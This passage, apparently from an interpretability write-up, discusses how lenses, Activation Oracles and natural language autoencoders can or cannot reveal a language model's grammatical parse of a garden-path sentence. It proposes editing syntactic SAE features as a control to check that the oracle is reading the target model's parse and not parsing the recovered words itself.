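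The absence of grammatical terms from the lens is therefore very weak evidence that the model has not parsed a sentence. At "the deer" in "While the man hunted the deer", the lens might not show "object" even if the model has taken the deer to be the object of "hunted". Asking the model about the grammar could make the word appear, but the question changes what the model represents, so the lens no longer shows what the model would have represented if it had read on without being asked. If "subject" and "object" both appeared, the lens would not show which noun each belonged to.

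The methods that contain a language model don't share all of these limits. An Activation Oracle learns from the whole activation, and its training includes questions about verb tense. One could ask it whether the deer is the object of "hunted". But text inversion is a particular problem here because the oracle can parse English by itself. Given activations from the first six words, it could reconstruct the words, be misled by the same garden path and give the same answer as the target without reading the target's parse from the activations. Similarly, if a natural language autoencoder's description quotes the sentence, the reconstructor may be able to work out the grammar from the quote.

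Here too, the control is to change the target model's parse while keeping the words the same. Hanna and Mueller did this by editing groups of syntactic SAE features. Researchers could make the same kind of edit in a model that has an oracle, confirm that the model's most likely next word has changed, and ask the oracle for the deer's grammatical role before and after the edit. If the answer changes from "object" to "subject", the oracle is reading the target's parse. If the answer stays "object", the oracle may be parsing the recovered words. For comparison, researchers could also swap the lens's directions for "subject" and "object" at the same position. This swap should have little effect on the next word if the model uses its parse without representing these labels.
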